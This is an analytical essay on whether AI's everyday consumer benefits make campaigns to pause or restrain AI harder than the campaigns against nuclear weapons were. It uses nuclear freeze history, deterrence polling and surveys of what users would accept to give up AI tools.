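# Consumer benefits of AI as an obstacle to restraint campaigns, compared with nuclear weapons

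## The contrast between nuclear weapons and AI, and the argument built on it

Campaigns to restrain a dangerous technology differ in what they ask ordinary people to give up. The movements against nuclear weapons wanted to limit something that governments owned and almost nobody outside the armed forces had ever touched. The campaigns to slow or halt the development of artificial intelligence (AI) are addressing a public that already uses it. In the United States, about half of adults use chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some observers infer that AI will be harder to restrain, because people defend what they enjoy. That inference depends on several claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

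In November 1982, Californians voted on a nuclear "freeze", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying further nuclear weapons. According to Ballotpedia's *California 1982 ballot propositions*, the measure required the governor to send a letter to the federal government proposing this halt. The official summary of the *Bilateral Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative* (1982) listed "no direct fiscal effect" on state and local budgets, and supporters did not have to change anything in their daily lives. On the same ballot, Californians rejected, by 56 to 44 percent, a scheme to pay people for returning drinks containers, which would have changed a small household routine. The two measures illustrate the difference between a policy that leaves supporters' habits alone and one that changes them, though the results can't tell us why people voted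 as they did.

The freeze passed narrowly, by 52.3 to 47.7 percent. President Ronald Reagan had come to the state that July to speak against it. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, quotes his warning that a freeze "would make this country desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail." Reagan argued on national security grounds and had no consumer benefit to defend.

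Someone who uses a chatbot every day may fear a more personal loss when she hears "pause AI". She may rely on the chatbot to draft awkward letters, explain a blood test or find an error in a spreadsheet, and some users turn to one for company. Campaigners have to address the fear of losing all this, whether or not any serious proposal would take it away.

### The campaigns

From the late 1950s, marchers demanded nuclear disarmament under the slogan "Ban the Bomb", most famously in Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. A parallel campaign opposed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which spread radioactive fallout. In November 1961 the American network Women Strike for Peace demonstrated against testing in 60 cities, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their nuclear tests to underground sites. According to a University of Notre Dame overview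 (2025), popular movements, including these campaigns and the later nuclear freeze movement, were behind most progress in nuclear arms control.

The nuclear freeze campaign began when Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed the idea to a meeting of peace groups in December 1979. By June 1982 it had drawn nearly a million people to a rally in New York and collected more than 2.3 million petition signatures. Wittner reports that five polls in 1983 found, on average, 72 percent of Americans in favour and 20 percent against. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* explains that the proposal would have stopped only new weapons and the modernisation of old ones, while both sides could maintain and replace their existing systems until they agreed on reductions. Supporters also promised that a halt would free money for other purposes. The theme of the New York rally was "Freeze the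 Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", and the Arms Control Association's *Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race* (2025) makes the same promise.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons goes further and bans the weapons outright for countries that join, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined. Laura Reed, looking back on her part in the antinuclear movement, attributes the treaty to a partnership between humanitarian organisations and states.

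In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. PauseAI started that year as a chat server run by its founder, Joep Meindertsma. Two of its current organisers, da Rui and Fournes, write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that it wants a pause on developing advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding international treaty. In October 2025, a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Da Rui and Fournes note that by 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, had said publicly that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on frontier AI,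 the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Activists were also collecting pledges for a march on Washington, and had a little over 1,000 when *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026.

Protests over AI have been far smaller than those of the nuclear freeze campaign. PauseAI describes a protest of 300 people in London as the largest on AI safety to date. It took place about three years after PauseAI was founded, and the freeze campaign was no older when it held its mass rally in New York. Comparing crowd sizes can't show how much of this gap is due to chatbots, because the campaigns also differed in other ways. Forsberg took her freeze proposal to an established network of pacifist and religious groups, in a country that had lived with nuclear weapons for more than thirty years. PauseAI has had less than $600,000 to spend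 since it began.

### Restraint, private benefit and public benefit

"Restraint" here means any deliberate limit on a technology's development, spread or use. Safety rules are the mildest kind and leave the product on sale. California's bill SB 1047 of 2024, for example, would have made developers of the largest AI models write safety plans and undergo yearly audits. Limits on use forbid only some applications. San Francisco, for example, barred its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. A development pause stops work on new and more powerful versions. Examples are the nuclear freeze and an AI pause, which is a halt, usually temporary, to training AI systems more capable than today's. A ban forbids the technology itself. Someone may favour audits but oppose a ban, so poll support for "regulating AI" is weak evidence of support for a pause.

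A private benefit is a gain that a person gets from using a product and notices as a user, such as an hour saved on a report. A public benefit is one that everyone shares, whether or not they use the product. The main benefit that governments claimed for nuclear weapons, deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening retaliation), is public. AI offers private benefits now, and its developers also promise public ones, such as faster science. Some gains are not clearly private or public. A patient whose hospital uses software to read scans may be better off without ever learning that the software exists, and she is unlikely to write to her representative to defend it.

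### Four premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nuclear weapons gave ordinary people no private benefit.
2. AI does give them private benefits.
3. Private benefits lower people's support for restraint.
4. The restraint that AI campaigners propose would remove those benefits.

If all four premises hold, campaigns to restrain AI face an obstacle that the nuclear campaigns did not. The first premise matters only to the comparison. If many people did benefit personally from nuclear weapons, for instance through jobs in warhead factories, the other three premises would still describe an obstacle for AI campaigners, though a less novel one. Even if the fourth premise is false, belief in it can damage the campaigns politically, because voters act on what they think a measure would take from them. The premises also don't establish how large the obstacle is, and it could be real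 but small compared with the effects of money, geopolitics or lack of interest.

The evidence on the first premise is the historical record of who earned a living from nuclear weapons, who felt safer because of them, and how strongly those people resisted disarmament. The narrow California result is also relevant, because nearly half the voters rejected a measure that would have taken nothing from their daily lives. The absence of private benefit therefore did not by itself make restraint popular. If people believe in a public benefit, they may be just as unwilling to give it up as a private one.

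Widespread use of chatbots does not establish the second premise, because the number of users does not measure how much they value the product. People try free products that they would hardly miss. They also adopt products because colleagues or classmates have, while wishing that nobody had them (a collective trap). Better evidence would come from asking people what payment they would accept to go without AI for a month, then paying some of them that amount and checking that they go without it.

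Three kinds of evidence can test the third premise, and each has a weakness. Surveys can compare users with non-users, but people who already like a technology are more likely to take it up, so a difference between the groups may not come from the benefit. Experimenters can avoid this problem by telling randomly chosen people about a benefit and measuring whether their view of the risk changes, but this captures only their response over a few minutes. Researchers can also study past campaigns against products that people used and valued, such as cars, and against products whose benefits consumers barely noticed, such as genetically modified crops. These cases had real stakes, but they differ in many ways besides consumer benefit. The strongest evidence against the premise would be a finding that users support restraint as readily as everyone else, or more readily because they have seen the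 product fail.

The nuclear freeze campaign offers a small test of a related idea, that support shrinks once restraint requires supporters to give something up. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a heavily amended, nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. That December the campaign changed tactics and pressed Congress to suspend money for particular tests and deployments, provided the Soviet Union halted the same activities. According to the National Academies, members could then no longer back the freeze while voting for the MX, a new long-range missile, as some had been doing, and the number of supporters fell. These supporters were politicians rather than consumers, but their response is still a reason to discount high polling numbers for any restraint, nuclear or AI, when respondents have not yet had to give anything up for it.

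The fourth premise can be checked against the texts of the proposals and the public's understanding of them. A halt to training more capable systems need not withdraw the ones already on sale, much as the nuclear freeze proposal left existing missiles in place. Users might still lose improvements they had come to expect.

### Who has made the comparison

Writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons seldom focus on consumers. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, list ten similarities and ten differences. Some of the differences are that AI is general purpose, that private companies lead its development and that it has not yet caused mass deaths. Klyman and Piliero mention that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in months, but only to show how quickly the subject became global. Their list omits those users' attachment to it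 because they ask how governments could stop AI from spreading to other states and to criminals. They therefore focus on two obstacles: developers are scattered across many firms and countries, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it openly. They conclude that governments should concentrate on norms of responsible behaviour instead of trying to lock down development.

The plainest statement of the contrast is a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, under the heading *Nuclear weapons [...] Why is there none of that for AI?*. The commenter writes that the world has seen what nuclear weapons do, whereas AI's lethality remains hypothetical and anyone with an internet connection can find proof that it is helpful or entertaining. This combines two differences, AI's benefits to consumers and the lack of a visible AI disaster. Their effects are hard to separate because people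 in 1982 had Hiroshima in mind and also had no use for a warhead. To explain why academics and people in the industry have organised so little, the commenter points mainly to money and the hope that AI developers will deal with the risks themselves as part of making a good product, rather than to consumer benefits.

Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, gives enjoyment more weight. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence, it lists five things a movement needs: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a story to tell, resources and political openings. It discusses popular affection for chatbots under grievances, writing that people are "currently more infatuated with AI than fearful of it" and calling this the first problem facing a future movement. It cites no survey. It also blames the abstractness of the risks and the gradual pace of automation,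 so even here private benefit is only part of one of the five requirements.

Other writers explain why AI safety has not drawn crowds without mentioning benefits that users would miss. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* points to the technology's novelty: ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, most people probably still think of such systems as chatbots for "funny little conversations", and extinction sounds to them like science fiction. On that account, the everyday product makes AI seem too trivial to fear, which could happen even if people did not value it. The post also notes that frontier AI companies heavily opposed SB 1047 and the governor vetoed it, although its audits and safety plans would not have taken chatbots away from users. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* partly blames the movement's demands, arguing that asking chief executives to promise a pause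 if everyone else pauses too will "only rally so many people".

PauseAI's organisers have an interest in knowing what stands in their way, but they do not list user attachment among their failure modes. The nearest entry is "Luddite-coding", the danger that the public will see them as enemies of technology in general. The term refers to the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Their remedy is to keep the message positive and avoid general anti-AI feeling. They say they lack a constituency that politicians can see, and they report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with their position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes were raising funds when they wrote this, so one would expect them to identify a problem that more organising would solve.

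Opponents of restraint do cite AI's benefits, but they compare AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, published by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, compares present fears of AI with the fear of nuclear power plants. It blames that fear for millions of premature deaths from the air pollution of other energy sources. It focuses on the many people who would benefit from faster AI development. Most of those benefits lie in the future, and some would reach people who never use a chatbot, so the argument is largely about public benefit and would still apply if every existing product stayed on sale.

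## What nuclear weapons offered the public

The first premise, that nuclear weapons gave ordinary people no private benefit, seems to hold, with one clear exception. Towns such as Los Alamos in New Mexico and Oak Ridge in Tennessee grew up around the weapons programme, and their residents lived on its wages, but they were a small part of the population. A much larger part believed that the weapons protected them, and campaigners against the bomb did better when their demands left that protection in place.

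### Deterrence as a public benefit

Deterrence works by making a government that is considering a nuclear strike weigh what it would gain against what it would lose if the victim struck back. The threat works only if enough of the victim's weapons would survive the first strike, which is one reason countries put missiles on submarines. The attacker must also believe that the victim would retaliate. The United States extends its threat of retaliation to attacks on its allies.

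Deterrence is meant to work in the minds of foreign leaders, where the public can't observe it. If no attack comes, deterrence may have worked, or the other side may never have meant to attack. Fear of retaliation may be why the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange, but so may moral revulsion at using such weapons, the superpowers' contentment with what they already had, or luck. Historians have no Cold War without nuclear weapons to compare with the real one. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* calls the absence of thermonuclear war "the most important nonevent in human history" but says "we don't really know why" it has lasted. People who believe in deterrence therefore have to take its benefit on trust, while someone who saves an hour by using a chatbot can at least see the finished report.

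People also cannot opt out of deterrence. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) gives two properties of a collective good: it is not feasible to exclude people who don't pay for it, and supplying it to one more person in the group costs little or nothing. A good may have one or both. Deterrence has both within a country. A submarine that prevents an attack on Chicago also protects a pacifist there who marched against the submarine, and protecting a newborn there costs nothing extra. Each person's share of the benefit is tiny and arrives whether or not they pay, so hardly anyone would buy defence voluntarily, and states tax people for it instead.

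Olson and Zeckhauser were mainly interested in how allies divide the cost of defence in general, not of nuclear weapons in particular. Their model predicts that the country that values the common defence most will pay more than its share, while small allies pay less than theirs. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 percent.

A voter can't lose the protection of nuclear weapons while her neighbours keep it, so in disarmament she fears a national disaster that may never come. Because this protection is a collective good, it is also hard to organise people to defend the weapons unless their salaries depend on them. Campaigners against the weapons face the same difficulty, since a lower risk of nuclear war is also a collective good, and people can enjoy it without ever going on a march.

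### How many people believe in it

Between about a quarter and about a half of Americans believe that nuclear weapons make them safer, depending on the question. *Majority in US Want to Learn More about Nuclear Policy* (Smeltz, Kafura and Weiner) describes a February 2023 survey of 1,133 adults for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign policy research group, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The Pew Research Center (2025) asked 2,530 adults a differently worded question in June 2025. That autumn, the polling company YouGov asked 1,148 adult citizens how the weapons made them feel.

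| Survey | What it asked about | Safer | Less safe | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smeltz and colleagues, 2023 | Effect of the US arsenal on the country's safety | 47% | 9% | 24% no difference, 19% don't know enough |
| YouGov, 2025 | Whether US possession makes respondents feel safer | 33% | 26% | 33% neither |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Effect of the development of nuclear weapons on US safety | 26% | 47% | 26% not sure |
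| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Effect of the development of nuclear weapons on world safety | 10% | 69% | 21% not sure |

One person could consistently give the most common answer in both the first and third rows, so the rows don't necessarily show that opinion reversed in a little over two years. The 2023 question is whether American weapons help, given that Russia and China have their own. The question about "the development of nuclear weapons" covers every country's. Someone who wishes that nobody had invented the bomb, but is glad that America has it because Russia does, would answer "safer" to the 2023 question and "less safe" to the other.

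Other differences make the surveys harder to compare. Respondents in June 2025 could not answer that the weapons made no difference, and Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president. YouGov found that 53 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in Trump's ability to make good decisions about nuclear weapons. It also found that 54 percent of Republicans but only 23 percent of Democrats felt safer because the country had them, compared with 61 and 45 percent in the 2023 survey. Some of the reported belief in deterrence may be trust in whoever commands the arsenal, but the questions differ too much to tell.

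Smeltz and colleagues also asked people whether they knew enough to judge if nuclear weapons benefited or harmed them personally. Only 41 percent said they did, and 58 percent said they did not. Yet 63 percent credited the weapons with a large national benefit, saying they had been effective at preventing conflict between the United States and other countries. It would be odd for people to be this unsure about whether cars or washing machines benefited them, and on this evidence the first premise still holds in its narrow form.

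### What the Sandia surveys measured

One or two poll questions can't show how firmly people hold a belief. Starting in 1993, researchers at the University of New Mexico ran longer telephone surveys for Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons and so had an interest in the subject. *Mass and Elite Views on Nuclear Security* (Herron, Jenkins-Smith and Hughes, 2000) reports four rounds from 1993 to 1999, each with between 1,301 and 2,490 members of the public. *Trends in Nuclear Security Assessments* extends the series to 2003.

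The interviewers asked seven questions about "external" benefits, such as how important nuclear weapons were for American influence, for the country's way of life and for preventing nuclear attack. The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from zero to ten. The average was 7.0 in 1995 and 7.1 in both 1999 and 2003, although they had expected it to fall once the Soviet Union was gone. The average rating of domestic risks from accidents, storage and transport fell from 6.1 in 1993 to 4.9 in 2003. The rating of risks from other countries' weapons and from nuclear terrorism stayed high, at about 6.5 in 2003.

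The benefit score is probably a little too high. One of the seven questions asked how important it was for the United States to remain a military superpower. Someone could think this important without caring about nuclear weapons, and it received the highest rating of the seven in 2003. Without it, the average for that year would be about 6.9. Interviewers also introduced the questions on deterrence by defining it as "preventing someone from using nuclear weapons against us". A respondent who had never thought about whether deterrence worked could easily infer from this definition that it did.

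The researchers also asked about domestic benefits, and the average was steady at 6.6 from 1995 to 1999. This is weak evidence against the first premise because of what the questions covered. Two of the three concerned the economic value of defence industry jobs and defence technology, with no mention of nuclear weapons. The third concerned whether having the nuclear arsenal let the country spend less on defence overall, and the average answer in 2003 was 3.87 on a scale from one to seven, slightly on the side of disagreement. The researchers did not ask whether respondents' own households gained anything.

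Herron and colleagues then tried to explain why people differed on how important it was to retain nuclear weapons. Their statistical model accounted for 42 percent of the variation, and perceived external benefits had more influence than any other factor in it, including political ideology and perceived risk. *Public perspectives of nuclear weapons in the post-cold war environment*, the report on the first round, had already linked both risks and benefits to the policies people preferred. The influence of perceived benefits is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who has just told an interviewer that nuclear weapons are extremely important for preventing an attack is unlikely to say that keeping them is unimportant. Still, it shows that a purely public benefit can be linked to opposition to disarmament about as closely as one could imagine a private benefit being.

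### Wanting the weapons and wanting them gone

Belief in deterrence did not make people fond of the weapons. Respondents in the 1999 Sandia survey mostly thought a world without them was desirable but unachievable in the foreseeable future. Asked how far the United States should cut its arsenal if Russia made matching, verified cuts, about 20 percent wanted to eliminate it and only about 11 percent wanted no reductions. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Do Nukes Make the US Safer?*, 66 percent of Americans said in 2020 that no country should be allowed to have nuclear weapons.

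Support for disarmament in these answers depends mostly on the condition that others disarm too. Given a choice of statements in a 2025 YouGov survey, 56 percent said that nuclear countries should get rid of their weapons only if all of them did, 14 percent said they should keep them, and 12 percent said they should get rid of them regardless. When asked in the same survey about the United States dismantling all its nuclear weapons, 39 percent were in favour and 39 percent were opposed. Some of those in favour presumably imagined that other countries would be doing the same.

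The widest evidence on this mixture comes from *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, for which Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries in June 2023. They scored each person from zero to three on approval of policies associated with deterrence: American nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack on an ally, the same response to a conventional attack on one, and the respondent's own government building or adding to a nuclear arsenal. A second score, also from zero to three, measured support for disarmament. People earned points for strongly believing that using nuclear weapons can't be morally justified, for wanting a smaller American arsenal and for supporting the 2017 treaty that bans the weapons.

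In every country a majority scored at least one point on both scales. About three-quarters of respondents supported the ban treaty, and support was almost as high in countries under American nuclear protection as in non-nuclear countries without it. Yet 53 percent of the sample would approve of the United States using nuclear weapons after a conventional attack on an ally. In Nigeria, which has ratified the ban, 56 percent would approve if their own government set out to build nuclear weapons. The overlap persisted among veterans, people with graduate degrees and people who worked in policy, so ignorance doesn't seem to explain it.

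It takes little to be counted in this majority. Someone who approves of retaliation after a nuclear attack and would also like the American arsenal to shrink scores on both scales, though the two views are compatible. Approving of retaliation also doesn't require believing that the threat of it keeps the peace. The most common result was well above the minimum, however, with respondents holding two views on one side and one or two on the other. Sukin and colleagues suggest several ways to reconcile such answers. People may want deterrence for themselves and disarmament for others, or prefer disarmament but settle for deterrence while disarmament is out of reach. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

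The second of these works like a collective trap, with countries in the place of consumers. Each country keeps its weapons because others have them, but would prefer that nobody did. If every country disarmed together, they would lose the main benefit of their arsenals but also most of the need for them. They would also lose any protection the weapons gave against conventional invasion. AI help with writing a letter is useful whether or not other people have it, so people would lose that benefit even if everyone agreed to give it up.

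### Three answers to deterrence

Opponents of atmospheric nuclear tests could point to fallout and hardly needed to discuss deterrence. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 men aboard fell ill, and one died that September. Campaigners in the United States concentrated on strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout. The body treats it much like calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and from milk into children's bones. From 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis collected hundreds of thousands of baby teeth to measure it.

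A parent could trust completely in nuclear deterrence and still object to strontium in milk, because the fallout itself protected nobody. Governments said they needed the tests to develop better weapons, but underground tests could replace them and supply most of the same information. In September 1963, the US Senate voted 80 to 19 to approve the treaty confining tests to underground sites. Gallup had found about six in ten Americans in favour and fewer than two in ten against. Fallout campaigners can't take all the credit for the treaty, because the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened leaders on both sides. The treaty also left the arms race largely intact, and the United States carried out more tests after it than before.

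The nuclear freeze went further, but it too would have preserved deterrence, because both superpowers would have kept their existing weapons. When Reagan spoke of nuclear blackmail, he was trying to persuade voters that the freeze would undermine deterrence. Public support for the freeze was vulnerable to this argument. In polls from 1982, majorities backed a freeze in general terms but opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union ahead.

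The 1984 presidential election shows that support for the freeze was only loosely tied to distrust of nuclear defence. Reagan won 49 states and 59 percent of the vote against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze. About seven in ten Americans had told pollsters the year before that they favoured it, so many people must have supported the freeze and still voted for its best-known opponent. The economy was growing and few voters chose a president on this question alone, but people could evidently want both a mutual halt and a president who promised military strength.

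British campaigners for unilateral disarmament challenged deterrence directly by calling for Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. The Labour Party's conference voted for unilateralism in 1960 and reversed itself in 1961. The party returned to unilateralism in the early 1980s and fought the 1983 general election promising a non-nuclear defence policy. It won 27.6 percent of the vote, its lowest share since 1918. It kept a non-nuclear policy for the 1987 election, won 30.8 percent, and abandoned unilateralism in 1989.

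Those defeats had other causes. A group of senior Labour politicians had left in 1981 to found a rival party, which split the opposition vote, and victory in the Falklands War of 1982 had made Margaret Thatcher's government more popular. Opinion surveys are a better measure of what people thought about disarmament itself. In 1983 the British Social Attitudes survey asked whether Britain should get rid of its nuclear weapons while persuading others to follow, or keep them until others agreed to reduce theirs. Roughly a fifth chose to get rid of them and three-quarters to keep them. The minority was somewhat larger later in the decade but never came close to half. Forty years later, the 12 percent of Americans who would disarm regardless look like a similar minority.

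The British result is odd because Britain belonged to NATO and, in Olson and Zeckhauser's terms, could have let the United States supply the deterrent and enjoyed the protection for free. Some advocates of a non-nuclear Britain wanted to stay in the alliance. Most voters were unwilling to rely on American protection, perhaps because they doubted that an American president would risk an American city to defend a British one, or because they valued the status of a nuclear power. Either way, an intangible benefit was enough to defeat the demand for a non-nuclear Britain. The absence of consumer products is therefore a poor explanation for whatever success the nuclear movements had. They did best when people could support their demands without giving up deterrence.

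### Atoms for Peace

American officials in the 1950s worried that the public associated atomic energy only with the bomb. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that governments with nuclear programmes should give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it in medicine, in farming and to supply electricity to countries short of power. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but it became more an inspector and adviser than the nuclear fuel bank Eisenhower had described. Through its "Atoms for Peace" programme, the United States sent exhibitions around the world, trained foreign scientists and supplied research reactors.

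The promises to households were even larger. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power stations later supplied electricity, but customers still paid for it.

Propaganda was part of the plan from the beginning. Stefan Possony, a strategist advising the government on psychological warfare, argued that people would accept the atomic bomb more readily if they also saw atomic energy put to constructive use. In *Total Cold War*, the historian Kenneth Osgood treats the campaign largely as an effort to make the public more comfortable with a nuclear build-up. The American stockpile grew from a little over 1,000 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

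The scheme did not give people a personal stake in nuclear weapons, because the electricity came from reactors and a country could scrap every warhead without losing it. One American programme, Project Plowshare, tried to get civilian benefits from the explosives themselves. Starting in 1957, its scientists proposed using nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals and to release natural gas from tight rock. They carried out 27 tests. The gas they released was radioactive, no company sold it to customers, and the government ended the programme in the 1970s.

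Historians have mixed views of the wider campaign. It helped to create the international inspections that still check civilian nuclear programmes, but it also spread knowledge and materials that governments could use to make weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States.

In a 1984 essay, the historian Paul Boyer named hopes for atomic energy as one reason American activism against the bomb collapsed after 1963. He also cited the test ban, which moved the explosions out of sight; the reassuring complexity of deterrence theory; and the Vietnam War, which took over the protest movement's attention. Boyer had no way to measure how much each contributed. But atomic energy didn't prevent a later revival of activism. Dozens of American reactors were supplying electricity when the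 freeze campaign held its New York rally in June 1982.

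## How much people use AI and what they would accept to give it up

AI gives many people private benefits, so the second premise holds, but many users put a low price on them. Most American chatbot users think chatbots make them more productive. But in a March 2026 survey, roughly half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month in return for about $11. A minority would have turned down $500.

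### Use and reported benefits

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people, found that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in the summer of 2024. Twenty-four percent used them daily, including 16 percent who did so several times a day or almost constantly. The most common purpose was looking for information (42 percent of all adults), followed by tasks at work (38 percent of adults with jobs). A quarter used chatbots for fun and a fifth for medical advice. Only 10 percent used them for emotional support and 4 percent for companionship, so few people would lose something like a friend by giving chatbots up.

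Respondents also said whether chatbots helped or hurt them in five respects. In the table, the first three columns of figures are percentages of all adults, including the half who don't use chatbots. The last column is the "helps" figure divided by 49 percent, the share of adults who use them.

| Effect on | Helps | Hurts | Neither | Helps, as a rough share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 30% | 5% | 14% | 61% |
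| How informed they are | 28% | 5% | 16% | 57% |
| Creativity | 21% | 11% | 17% | 43% |
| Happiness | 8% | 5% | 36% | 16% |
| Relationships | 6% | 7% | 35% | 12% |

Most users evidently find that chatbots help them get things done, but few think chatbots make them happier. The answers don't show how large the gains are, because someone who saves two minutes a week and someone who saves two hours a day would both answer "helps".

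Other counts of users are a little higher or lower, depending on what they include. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) estimates that about 41 percent of people used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other media on request) for work in November 2025, which is close to Pew's figure for chatbots. Sixty percent of the adults in Pew's survey said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than used chatbots, but search engines show these summaries to people who haven't asked for them.

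By December 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to OpenAI figures reported in dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). The number of weekly users had tripled since February 2025. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) explains that the subscriber figure includes both individuals and accounts that businesses buy for their staff. So only about one user in twelve pays or has an employer who does. The others may value ChatGPT highly but find the free version good enough, so the fact that they don't pay doesn't show how much they would miss it.

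What people ask ChatGPT to do has also changed. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports OpenAI data in which practical advice has become the largest category, at 28.1 percent, and coding help has fallen to 4.6 percent. An OpenAI product lead quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* said that over the past year users had shifted toward looking up people, places and products and asking about money and health. An ordinary search engine is a substitute for much of this, since it supplies most of the same benefit. For example, someone who used a chatbot to compare vacuum cleaners can go back to reading reviews.

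### The willingness-to-accept experiment

Economists measure the benefit of a product by its consumer surplus, which is its value to users beyond what they pay. For a free chatbot, this is the whole value, and there is no price from which to estimate it. Economists can instead measure each user's willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which she would give the product up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) did this for AI in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, using surveys of American users in July 2025 and March 2026. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays its members to answer surveys, and used quotas to match the samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. They screened out anyone who had never used generative AI, which left 1,908 usable responses in March 2026.

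Each person said whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one sum of money. A computer picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and about 270 people saw each one. People could only accept or refuse, so they had no reason to name an inflated price in the hope of bargaining. Because the sums were assigned at random, the seven groups should have valued AI about equally on average, so differences in the share who accepted should come from the size of the offer.

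The researchers then fitted a logit curve, an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 100 percent, to the responses. For an offer of p dollars,

share accepting = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β ln p)))

The number β controls how quickly acceptance rises with the offer, and α shifts the whole curve towards higher or lower prices. Because the price enters as a logarithm, doubling an offer from $10 to $20 has the same effect in the formula as doubling it from $100 to $200.

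The median is the offer that half of users would accept. The formula gives one half when α + β ln p equals zero, so the median is exp(−α/β). In March 2026 it was about $11.

The mean was $124.50. The researchers calculated it by adding up the share of users who would refuse each offer, over every price from $0 to $500. This works because someone who values AI at $30 refuses every offer below $30 and accepts every offer above it, and so counts as $30. The researchers stopped at $500 because they had made no higher offers, so someone who would have held out for $5,000 counts as $500.

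The last step turns one user's monthly value into a national total for the year. The United States has about 206 million adults aged 18 to 64, and a separate survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 56 percent of adults used generative AI in late 2025, which makes about 115 million users. At $124.50 per user per month, the consumer surplus is about $172 billion a year. This leaves out everyone aged 65 or over, many of whom use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with an estimate of $14.2 billion for the industry's worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, and conclude that users keep most of the value.

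The equivalent total for July 2025 was $116 billion, from a mean of $98 and about 99 million users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two medians for that survey, $3.39 in their main table and $2.27 in parts of the text, and don't explain the difference. Depending on which is correct, the median either more than tripled or quintupled over the next eight months. It clearly rose, but the growth rate is too uncertain to quote. A smaller survey in December 2024 had put the median at 52 cents.

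Nguyen's web page *What is generative AI worth?*, which has the same title as the paper, adds a third survey from July 2026. The national total had reached $183 billion, but individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, and all of the growth came from additional users. New users may value AI less than early adopters do, which would lower the average even if nobody changed their mind. OpenAI reported in June, in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time, so the new users could come to value it more. Two surveys four months apart are not enough to show whether valuations have levelled off.

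### How many users would miss it

The mean is about eleven times the median because a minority of users value AI far more than everyone else. The fitted curve can be roughly reconstructed from the published mean and median. If ten typical users were ordered by the payment they would accept, the first five would take $7 or less, and about three of those would take $1. The next three would want about $19, $52 and $167. The last two would refuse $500, but the calculation counts each of them as $500. The ten amounts average about $125, mostly because of the last two users, while the median lies between the fifth and sixth amounts.

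On this reading, about three in ten users, or some 34 million people, would want more than $100 to go without AI for a month. The other 80 million or so would take $100 or less. The 34 million make up about one in six American adults under 65. A similar share of adults, 16 percent, told Pew that they use chatbots several times a day or more, but nobody has shown that the two groups are the same people.

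The curve may overstate how many users are devoted. It implies that about 18 percent of users would refuse $500, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12 percent did. On the other hand, the $500 cap means we don't know how much more some of those people would have wanted.

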